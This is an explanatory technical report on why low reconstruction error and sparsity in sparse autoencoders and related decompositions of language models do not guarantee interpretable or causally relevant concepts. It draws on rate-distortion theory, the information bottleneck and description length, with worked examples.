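# Why good reconstruction does not guarantee useful concepts in model decompositions

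## What is a model decomposition, and what do its usual scores measure?

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers in between result from training, not human design, and a person can't tell what they mean just by looking at them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these internals to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Much of this work is decomposition, in which researchers rewrite something inside the network as a sum of simpler parts and hope that each part stands for one concept.

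*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "concept" loosely to mean any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts. Examples include a dog, the colour red and words of praise. A unit that the network relies on would also count, even if no human language has a name for it.

### Concepts as directions

At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. The list has perhaps 768 numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. Geometrically, it is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

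A single entry of an activation (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things, so looking for concepts by checking what makes each neuron large tends to fail. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that represents one concept monosemantic. Most of them have therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

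If concepts are directions, a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which colours are stored in two dimensions. Red is the arrow (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows are 120° apart. A colour is stored as the sum of the three arrows, each multiplied by the amount of red, green or blue it represents. Because two numbers now encode three, some different colours are stored as the same point. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) are both stored as (1/3, 0).

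A sparsity rule that no colour may mix more than two of the primaries removes the collision, because every point in the plane then corresponds to exactly one mixture. The rule also excludes salmon and white, which need all three primaries. Sparse decompositions of language models rely on a similar assumption, that only a few of the very many possible concepts are present at any one token.

We know less about how far real models use superposition than the idea's popularity suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks and left open what carries over to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still list it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, are not enough on their own to prove superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two concepts that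 each occupy one neuron and rotate the pair by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the concepts' directions are still at right angles and do not overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a model's stored activations. It rewrites each activation as a short list of active parts and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, slightly simplified, an activation x goes through two steps:

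z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset c, multiplies the result by a matrix E that has one row per latent, and adds a bias b. This gives each latent a number. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or on with some strength. The list of strengths, z, is the code.

The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one direction in activation space, called its atom, and these atoms are the columns of D. The decoder multiplies each atom by the strength of its latent, sums the results and adds the offset back. Together, the atoms form the dictionary, which usually has many more atoms than the activation space has dimensions. For example, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

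Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error between the original and its reconstruction. It depends on the size of the error but not its direction. The second term is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. Minimizing this term pushes latents towards zero.

The aim is a small number of active latents, but the usual penalty is on the sum of their strengths, because a count changes only in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. An SAE could lower this penalty without activating fewer latents by making the strengths tiny and the atoms long, so researchers usually fix every atom at length one. The penalty also pulls the strengths of latents that should be active below their proper values, an effect called shrinkage.

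The TopK variant avoids both problems by keeping the k largest latents, setting the rest to zero and training on the squared error alone. Researchers hope that the latents will turn out to be concepts, but neither version's loss contains a term for concepts.

### L0 and explained variance

Researchers evaluate a trained SAE with two numbers that correspond to the two terms of the loss. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

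We can compute both in the colour plane, using the three arrows as atoms. In this example, an activation contains red at strength 1 and green at strength 0.2, so it lies at (0.9, 0.173). The encoder uses the atoms as its rows, with no offset or bias, and gets 0.9 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.6 for blue. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and keeps red at 0.9, so the decoder returns (0.9, 0).

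One latent is active, so L0 is 1. The squared error is 0.173², or 0.03. If the three colours are equally strong on average, the average activation is the origin, and the activation's squared distance from it is 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. The explained variance for this one activation is 1 − 0.03/0.84, or about 0.96. That score looks excellent for a single latent, but green is missing from the code.

A better code exists. Red at 1 and green at 0.2 rebuilds the activation exactly, at the cost of a second latent:

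| Code (red, green, blue) | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance | Loss at λ = 0.05 | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The true code has the lower loss under the weak penalty, but the code without green has the lower loss under the strong one. Lowering red further to 0.8 reduces that loss to 0.20, an effect called shrinkage. The encoder also affects which code the SAE produces. Older sparse coding methods searched for the best code for each input separately, and a search would find the exact code here. Searching is too slow for the volume of activations a language model produces, so an SAE uses a single pass through its encoder instead. In this example, that pass misses green whatever the value of λ.

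In practice, researchers compute both figures over a large sample of tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes an SAE variant for text that unfolds over time, sums the variance of the error over all dimensions and divides it by the summed variance of the activations. Gao and colleagues report a similar ratio, the remaining error relative to the error from always predicting the mean. Extra active latents make reconstruction easier, so neither figure means much without the other. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and compare the curves. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend L0 values between 20 and 200. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction resembles the one between rate and distortion in information theory.

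### Transcoders and weight decompositions

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has almost the same design, but it takes a layer's input and learns to reproduce that layer's output through a sparse code. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to replace MLP sublayers, the blocks of neurons between a language model's attention layers. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, fidelity and readability.

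Weight decompositions split a network's parameters rather than its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Methods of this kind also aim to keep the output intact when researchers switch off any combination of the unneeded components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made that test harder by searching for the combinations that damage the output most, whereas an earlier method tried combinations at random. They applied their method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The goals are again sparsity and faithful reconstruction, but these methods must reconstruct the weights and the output.

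### Why the field uses these scores

None of these scores measures whether a latent matches a concept, because nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to compare latents against. Karvonen and colleagues say that researchers optimize sparsity and fidelity because they lack labels for a model's internal features.

With artificial data, researchers can check latents against known concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 concepts that its makers chose. A researcher can pair each latent with its closest true concept and count how often the latent fires when it should not, or stays off when it should fire. For a real model, we have no such list of true concepts, and it may be a mistake to assume that one exists. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method aims to find a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, say in a footnote that one would first have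 to accept that networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms.

Explained variance and L0 can be measured without a list of the concepts to be found. They take little compute, apply to any model, and can be targeted directly in training. Also, if activations are sums of a few concept directions, then a dictionary that rebuilds them from a few atoms has some chance of having found those directions. Early results encouraged this view. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which was which, and saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

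So the scores are proxies, and the field relies heavily on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes progress in SAE design as a series of small changes, each justified by proxy metrics, with later work building on whichever variant scored best. An error in the proxies would therefore carry over from one design to the next. Gao and colleagues had already warned that the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was not the end goal. An SAE with infinitely many latents could give every possible activation its own latent, reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time, and be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

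### Three meanings of a useful concept

Gao and colleagues describe the end goal as "features useful for applications", which can mean at least three things. For example, a latent might fire on French text.

The latent may be useful because people can understand it. Someone who reads the passages that activate it sees what they have in common, labels the latent "French text" and can predict which new passages will activate it. The latent could meet this standard even if nothing later in the network depended on it.

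A latent may be useful because the model uses it. If the model uses a latent labeled "French", suppressing that latent should make the model less likely to continue in French, and strengthening it should make French more likely. In this report, causal relevance means the degree to which changing a latent changes the model's behavior in the way we would expect from its label. A concept can be causally relevant without being understandable, since a network may well compute with units that no person could name.

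A latent may also be useful because knowing about it helps someone predict the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues measure this as the share of a model's behaviors on new inputs that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. A latent can be readable and causally active and still not improve these predictions. For example, people might already be able to guess from the prompt that the answer will be in French, or the model might have a second route to the same output that the explanation leaves out.

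Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions with a scale of six claims about a feature. The first is that the activation encodes the feature. The higher claims include that the feature's direction has been recovered, that the model's behavior is preserved when a reconstruction replaces the activation, that the model uses the feature causally, and that the account predicts what happens under conditions it was not fitted to. They warn that one level does not necessarily imply the next. Explained variance does not correspond to any level, because it measures how closely a reconstruction matches the activation, without reference to any concept.

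Karvonen and colleagues call the curve of sparsity against fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. This leaves open which of the three kinds of usefulness, if any, are guaranteed when a decomposition rebuilds a model's activations well from a few active latents.

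## What does low reconstruction error guarantee?

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, gives an exact but narrow answer to this question. It goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A continuous quantity, such as a voltage or an activation, can take infinitely many values, so an exact copy would need infinitely many bits. A receiver usually needs only a close enough copy, and Shannon worked out how many bits that takes.

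### The rate-distortion function

The theory starts from a source X, which produces values with known probabilities, and a reconstruction X̂, which the receiver gets in place of X. A distortion measure d(x, x̂) measures how bad it is to receive x̂ when the source produced x. For an SAE, x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and d(x, x̂) is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

The length of the message is the mutual information I(X; X̂), the average number of bits by which seeing the reconstruction reduces uncertainty about the original. A reconstruction that revealed only whether a fair coin had landed heads would carry one bit. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information compatible with an average distortion of at most D:

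R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all rules p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here p(x̂ | x) is the probability of each reconstruction given the original value, and E is the average. Shannon proved that a sender who encodes long runs of values together can get as close as they like to distortion D over a channel that carries R(D) bits per value, and that no scheme can do so over a channel that carries fewer bits. The curve is also convex, as Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues note in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), so each further cut in error takes at least as many bits as the last cut of the same size.

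All of this holds for whatever distortion measure the user chooses. Shannon listed several, including squared error, absolute error and squared error with some frequencies weighted more heavily than others. For speech, Shannon suggested an "intelligibility" criterion, the share of words that a listener gets wrong, and noted that the ear is fairly insensitive to phase. A recording could therefore have a large squared error and still be perfectly intelligible. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, treat the source and the distortion function as the two inputs to any compression problem. The theory gives the lowest bit rate that meets a chosen standard, but it can't determine whether that standard is the right one. Charalambous and colleagues call the usual measures "fundamentally task-agnostic", and a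 measure defined by a task can lead to a very different code.

### Where squared error spends its bits

For a single Gaussian (bell-curve) quantity with variance σ², the function has a simple form under squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

Cutting the error to a quarter always takes one more bit. If the tolerated error is as large as the variance, the receiver needs no message, because always guessing the mean is accurate enough.

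Suppose a sender encodes several independent Gaussian components and must keep their total error within a limit. Each bit given to a component cuts that component's error to a quarter, so a bit removes the most error where the remaining error is largest. The best plan is to keep giving bits to the component with the largest remaining error until the total meets the limit. Every component that received bits then has the same error, λ. A component with variance σ² above λ gets ½ log₂(σ²/λ) bits, while one with variance below λ gets none and the receiver uses its mean as the estimate.

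Engineers call this reverse water-filling. The variances are like columns of different heights standing in water of depth λ, and only the columns that rise above the surface receive bits. If the components are correlated, the same procedure applies to the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently.

Suppose that an activation has two independent components, with variances 9 and 0.25, and that the network's behavior depends only on the sign of the second. At a threshold of 0.25, the first component gets ½ log₂(9/0.25), or about 2.58 bits. The second gets no bits because its variance equals the threshold. Each component contributes 0.25 to the error, for a total of 0.5 out of a total variance of 9.25.

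A sender who cared about the behavior would instead send one bit, the sign of the second component. The receiver's best reconstruction would then set the first component to zero and the second to about 0.4 or −0.4, the average of the positive or negative half of the bell curve.

| Message | Bits | Squared error | Explained variance | How often the receiver gets the sign right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
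| Best code for squared error, λ = 0.25 | 2.58 | 0.50 | 94.6% | 50%, by guessing |
| Best code for squared error, λ = 0.05 | 4.91 | 0.10 | 98.9% | 85% |
| Sign of the second component only | 1 | 9.09 | 1.7% | 100% |

The first code is the best possible one for its budget and explains 94.6% of the variance, but it is useless for predicting the behavior. A message less than half as long determines the behavior completely and explains only 1.7% of the variance. Even with nearly five bits, the second code gets the sign wrong about one time in seven. Raising the first variance from 9 to 900 while keeping the threshold at 0.25 increases the explained variance to 99.9%, but the code still contains no information about the sign. No pass mark below 100% explained variance can rule this out for every possible activation.

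The example is deliberately extreme, since its behavior depends only on the weak component. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much error a real vision model's activations can contain before performance drops. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a large image model, more and more coarsely and passed them to frozen readouts trained on the original activations. Image classification and segmentation hardly got worse until explained variance fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

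So these three tasks did not depend on the last tenth of the variance. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not hold for an SAE with the same score, because rounding tends to keep some noisy information about most directions, whereas a code that minimizes squared error can remove the weak ones entirely.

### The SAE as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. The sender runs the encoder and transmits the code, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use Shannon's terms, where the code is the message, L0 is a proxy for the rate and squared error is the distortion. Sender and receiver agree on the SAE's parameters in advance, so these do not count towards the rate.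 Mencattini and colleagues consider rate and distortion insufficient and add a third axis for latents that mix concepts.

Squared error gives an SAE an incentive to neglect faint or rare concepts because they carry little variance. This incentive is similar to the one in Shannon's problem, although an SAE does not solve that problem exactly. Suppose that an activation is a sum of 1,000 independent concepts with perpendicular directions, each present on 1% of tokens at strength 1. Each concept contributes a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, to a total of 9.9. A dictionary that lacks one of these concepts loses 0.1% of explained variance. If the missing concept is a hundred times rarer than the others, the loss is about 0.001%, which is too small to notice on a benchmark.

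The translation is also loose because L0 counts active latents, not bits. A receiver who learns that 50 latents are active still has to learn which 50. With n latents in the dictionary and k active, there are "n choose k" possible sets, and identifying one of them takes log₂(n choose k) bits if all are equally likely. For an SAE with an L0 of 50, this is about 586 bits if the dictionary has 65,536 latents and about 385 bits if it has 4,096. Identifying 84 active latents in the smaller dictionary takes about as many bits as identifying 50 in the larger one.

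Sending the strength of each active latent takes further bits, and the number depends on how precisely the strength must be specified. A wider SAE also needs more bits to identify each active latent, so comparing SAEs of different widths by L0 alone leaves out this difference. The limiting case is the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues warned about. Its L0 is 1, but the number of bits needed to identify the active latent grows without limit.

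### Choosing an SAE by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to replace L0 with the number of bits. They start from the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor that prefers the shortest description among those that are accurate enough. For a code with L0 active latents out of n, and B bits for each strength, they give an approximate upper bound:

description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ n)

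They apply this bound to a published SAE for GPT-2, an early language model. The SAE has 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on average. With seven bits for each active latent's strength, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. This is higher than necessary because it includes bits for the order of the 65 latents, which is irrelevant. Without them, the total is about 1,100 bits. Sending the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

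The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for it. The paper prints 13,993, the number you get by multiplying the seven bits by the number of bits needed to name the latent, instead of adding the two. The SAE has the shortest message with either figure, but the comparison somewhat favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact. The extreme dictionary would also be unimaginably large, and a full count would include the bits needed to send it.

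To choose an SAE this way, a researcher sets a maximum error and trains SAEs of different widths and sparsities that stay within it. The researcher then rounds the latents' strengths as coarsely as that limit allows, calculates the average message length from how often each latent takes each value, and keeps the SAE with the shortest average message.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The SAEs all had roughly the same reconstruction error, so explained variance could not distinguish them, but their atoms looked quite different. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns. Very wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The SAE with the shortest description length was between these extremes, and its atoms resembled pen strokes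 that could be reused in several digits. Choosing by L0 alone, the number of active latents, would have favored the SAEs that memorized digits.

This result is encouraging, but it rests on inspecting the atoms of SAEs for small images. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test whether the strokes affect any network's behavior, and they say they do not guarantee an SAE's latents are the true factors behind the data.

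Description length also changes the verdict on feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Take two concepts, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can give each concept its own latent and switch on both when A and B occur together. It can also learn three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstructions are identical. The figures below follow from the formulas in the paper, which add up the cost of sending each latent separately:

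| Inputs with both concepts | Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (A and B independent) | Three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% (A and B strongly correlated) | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% (A and B strongly correlated) | Three latents | 0.12 | 0.685 |

L0 favors the three-latent code in both cases. Description length favors the two original concepts when they are independent, which is the answer most people would want, but it favors the three-latent code when the concepts usually occur together. So description length limits splitting without preventing it. Its choice depends on how often the concepts coincide in the data, not on whether A and B are separate concepts to a person or to the network.

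The preference also depends on sending each latent separately. A sender who encoded the latents jointly would need the same number of bits for both codes, since the receiver can work out either one from the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate encoding on grounds of interpretability, not compression. They require what they call independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each latent without considering the others, and that the explanation of several active latents is the sum of their separate explanations. Without a requirement like this, the shortest message could be one that nobody can interpret.

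Counting bits can also favor structures that L0 penalizes. Suppose that half of all inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. A standard SAE can use one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which gives an L0 of 0.5 and uses 1.62 bits. A hierarchical code has a latent for animals and sends a second one, for birds, only when the first is active. This raises L0 to 0.75 but reduces the number of bits to 1.5.

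Fel and colleagues used the same principle on DINOv3 to compare SAEs with codes made of blocks, which are groups of directions that switch on and off together. Naming 25 active blocks out of 2,048 takes about 191 bits. With two directions per block, that is about half the bits needed to name 50 single directions out of 4,096. They also counted the bits for the strengths, a share of the dictionary, and the correction of any error above the tolerance. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions and beat single directions at every width and sparsity they tried. They needed such a criterion because reconstruction kept improving with more blocks, more active blocks or larger blocks, so "reconstruction fidelity alone cannot rank the featurizers".

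Using description length does not remove the earlier difficulty with squared error, because someone still has to choose the tolerance and the measure it applies to. In the two-component example, with a tolerated squared error of 0.5, the shortest code omits the sign. Fel and colleagues took their tolerance from the three image tasks, but they still limited squared error. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow a tolerance on how much worse the network predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, which measures error in the model's output instead of in the activation.

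The number of bits is also an imperfect guide to how easily a person can follow the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations of neural networks, measures conciseness by the bits needed to describe the latents. The message is short for a receiver who already has the decoder, but a person would first have to learn what thousands of latents mean, which the bit count doesn't include. Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose among finished SAEs, so a researcher also has to train many of them to find the best one.

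### What a low error does establish

A low reconstruction error limits how much of the activation the reconstruction can have lost, measured by squared error. It also limits the loss along any single direction, because the total squared error is the sum of the errors along perpendicular directions. If an SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained and some direction holds 35% of the variance, the reconstruction can have lost at most a fifth of the variance along that direction. For a direction that holds less than 7%, the limit guarantees nothing, because the reconstruction could miss that direction completely and still leave only 7% of the total variance unexplained.

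The published GPT-2 SAE leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained in a space of 768 dimensions. At most 14 perpendicular directions can each hold more than 7% of the variance, because 15 would total more than 100%. The SAE could miss any one of the other 754 or more directions completely and still get the same score. It could not miss all of them at once, but the unexplained variance equals that of about 54 average directions, and the score doesn't show which directions it comes from.

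Shannon's function R(D) gives the minimum number of bits about the original that a reconstruction must carry if its average error is at most D. In the two-component example, an error of 0.5 guarantees 2.58 bits, but all of them may concern the first component. This figure assumes that the components are Gaussian. Shannon showed that a Gaussian source needs the most bits for a given variance, so the guarantee for real activations can be weaker than the Gaussian formula suggests.

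A high reconstruction error does not prove that information is missing. If a reconstruction returned every activation at half its length, measured from the average, its explained variance would be only 0.75, yet doubling those lengths would restore the original. Shrinkage in SAEs is a milder case of this.

To get a limit on changes in behavior from a limit on error, we also need to know how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a small error. If it amplifies errors by at most a known factor, a small enough error guarantees a small change in output. The two-component example has no such factor, because an arbitrarily small error near zero can flip the sign and therefore change the behavior.

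None of these guarantees concerns individual latents. Squared error and R(D) depend only on the activation and its reconstruction, not on the code z. Two SAEs that return the same reconstruction for every input have the same distortion and preserve the same information, even if one represents French text with a single latent and the other with thirty.

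## What changes when compression is judged by a task?

A code with a low squared error can still omit information that the network's behavior depends on. So another way to judge the code is to choose an outcome that matters and measure how much worse someone predicts it from the code than from the full activation.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argued that choosing a distortion measure amounts to choosing which features of a signal matter. In their main example, speech, a transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps every word. But nobody knows exactly which components of the sound a listener's brain uses, so nobody can write down the correct distortion measure. It is easier to name a second variable that the code should help predict, such as the transcript.

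Call the signal X, the code Z and the second variable Y. The encoder sees only X. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the encoding rule p(z|x) that minimizes

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term is the rate, and the second counts the bits that the code carries about Y. The number β sets how many bits of rate one bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best code sends nothing, and as β grows the best code becomes more detailed.

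The formula contains no distortion measure, but one follows from it. The encoder learns about Y only through X, so Z can't carry more information about Y than X does. The shortfall is

I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y) = E[D_KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))]

Here p(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given the signal, and p(y|z) is its probability given only the code. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits someone needs to record outcomes if they plan for the second distribution when the first is the true one. No code can change I(X; Y), so minimizing the original formula is the same as minimizing

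I(X; Z) + β E[D_KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))]

This is a rate plus β times a distortion, as in Shannon's problem. For any fixed distortion d(x, z), the best rule is to use code value z with a probability proportional to p(z) · 2^(−β d(x, z)), so that each signal mostly goes to code values that represent it well. Putting the divergence in place of d gives the solution that Tishby and colleagues derived, written here in bits:

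p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−β D_KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

N(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is called self-consistent because the equations depend on each other. The distortion depends on what each code value predicts, which depends on which signals share that code value. A program can start from a guess and apply the three equations in turn until the numbers stop changing noticeably. This works for small problems with known probabilities. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes an exact solution as infeasible for complicated distributions, even numerically.

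Tishby and colleagues stress that they never assumed the divergence and that it "emerged" from the problem. This is true once we accept that the code should preserve information about Y. But someone still has to choose Y, and a poor choice can do as much damage as a poor choice of distortion measure.

### The bottleneck in a language model

For a language model, let X be one layer's activations for all the tokens so far, and let Y be the next token the model produces. Then p(y|x) is the model's own output distribution. The distortion is the number of extra bits needed to record the model's next token for someone who knows only the code.

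The distance between two activations no longer matters. Suppose two equally common activations both lead the model to give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.1. A code can merge them without losing any information about the model's prediction, however far apart they are. If the second activation led to a probability of only 0.7 for "Paris", merging would lose about 0.05 bits on average. If it led to 0.1, merging would lose 0.53 bits, even if the two activations were close together.

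In the earlier two-component example, the behavior depended only on the sign of the weak component. With that sign as Y, the best code sends nothing when β is below 1 and exactly the sign when β is above 1. The strong component never gets any bits, although it holds 97% of the variance.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy consider the case where X and Y are jointly Gaussian, which can be compared with reverse water-filling. Each relevant direction of X has a number λ, the share of its variance that remains once we know Y. The direction gets bits only when β exceeds 1/(1 − λ). This threshold is 1.25 for λ = 0.2 and 10 for λ = 0.9, and a direction with λ = 1 never gets bits because it is unrelated to Y. Making a component a thousand times larger doesn't change its λ, whereas under squared error that component would get most of the bits.

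Mutual information stays the same under any reversible rewriting of the signal or the code. Arbitrary differences of scale therefore do not affect it, but we also cannot use it to choose between two sets of latents that carry the same information.

### Coding for machines

Engineers face the same choice in coding for machines, where a camera sends pictures to software instead of a human viewer. Harell, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rate-Distortion Theory in Coding for Machines and its Applications* that a substitute for the task, such as squared error on the image, can't beat the task itself as a target. Among the codes that reach a given squared error with the fewest bits, some do better at the task than others. A code designed for the task can match the best of them with no more bits. It needs fewer if, roughly, the squared-error code uses bits to distinguish reconstructions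 that lead to the same answer.

Their toy example has two classes of points in a plane, "squares" and "circles". The horizontal position is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both classes. The vertical position is close to 1 for squares and close to 3 for circles. If the sender can send only one bit, it minimizes squared error by sending whether the point lies in the left or right half. That explains 67% of the variance, but the receiver has to guess the class and is wrong 50% of the time. Sending whether the vertical position is near 1 or near 3 would explain only 11% of the variance but would always identify the class.

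In the second half of the example, a first processing step, like an early part of a network, moves the points so that each class forms a small ring far from the other. The best one-bit code for squared error now separates the classes perfectly. Harell and colleagues looked for the same effect in real image classifiers by dividing the squared distance between neighboring classes' centers by the spread within the classes. In the classifier VGG16, tested on ten kinds of images, this ratio rose from 0.04 for the raw pixels to 1.0 in a late layer.

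Squared error may be a better stand-in for the task in some layers than in others. In a network that labels every pixel, matching a layer beyond the most compact one gave worse results, so going deeper does not always help. A language model also has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so ten well-separated clusters would not be enough.

### A hidden meaning behind an observed signal

In the information bottleneck, the sender observes one variable and the receiver wants to know another. Information theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s as remote, or indirect, source coding. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the two problems match if the receiver assigns a probability to every outcome and has a loss of log(1/q), where q is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

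Liu, Zhang and Poor (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Characterizing Semantic Information*, extend the indirect problem to a receiver who wants both the meaning and the signal. A hidden state S stands for the meaning, and an observation X for the appearance. The sender sees only X. The receiver produces an estimate Ŝ of the state and a reconstruction X̂ of the observation, and each has its own distortion limit:

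R(D_s, D_a) = min I(X; Ŝ, X̂), subject to E[d̂_s(X, Ŝ)] ≤ D_s and E[d_a(X, X̂)] ≤ D_a

Nobody observes the state, so the sender can't measure the error in an estimate of it. Liu and colleagues therefore replace that error with its expected value given the observation, d̂_s(x, ŝ) = E[d_s(S, ŝ) | X = x]. This turns the indirect problem into an ordinary compression problem with two limits on error.

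One of the paper's Gaussian cases shows how much the two goals can differ in the bits they require. Suppose nine sensors measure the same quantity S, which has variance 1, and each adds its own independent noise, also with variance 1. Even an estimate of S from all nine readings has a squared error of at least 0.1. By the paper's formulas, a code that explains 90% of the variance in the readings takes 12.1 bits and allows an estimate of S with an error of 0.118. A code that sends only an estimate of S reaches the same error with 2.8 bits. The other 9.3 bits describe the sensors' noise.

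Here, minimizing squared error wastes bits but keeps the information about S, because S lies along the direction with the most variance. Explained variance would still rank the codes misleadingly. Rebuilding the readings from the 2.8-bit message would explain only 54% of their variance, even though that message is just as informative about S.

In interpretability, X would be an activation and S a concept that a researcher cares about, such as whether the text is sarcastic. Researchers usually care about more than one concept, and Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources*, allow several hidden states, each with its own limit on distortion. They also show that, at a fixed rate, accuracy about the state trades off against accuracy about the observation. In speech, the words are the state, but a listener also uses the waveform to judge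 the speaker's emotion and identity. A limit on distortion of the words alone would not guarantee that the compressed signal preserves either.

### Many tasks at once

Listing every task in advance is often impossible. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021), Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues instead ask the user to specify which changes to the input never matter. For recognizing objects in photographs, these might be small rotations or changes in brightness. Two inputs are equivalent if they differ only by such changes, and a task is invariant if equivalent inputs have the same probabilities of each answer.

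A maximal invariant, M(X), is a label for the group of equivalent inputs that X belongs to. It is the same for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent. Predicting M(X) is the hardest invariant task, because someone who knows M(X) can do every other invariant task as well as someone who has the original. A code therefore has to support only this one task, and the minimum rate is

Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

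where H[M(X)] is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to send it, and δ is the largest loss in prediction, in bits, that the user accepts on any invariant task. The rate is zero if δ is larger than the entropy.

If we flip a fair coin n times and the order of the flips never matters, the number of heads is a maximal invariant. Sending the whole sequence takes n bits, but sending the number of heads takes only on the order of log n. For 1,000 flips, that is about 6 bits instead of 1,000. The receiver knows the total but can't tell whether the first two flips matched.

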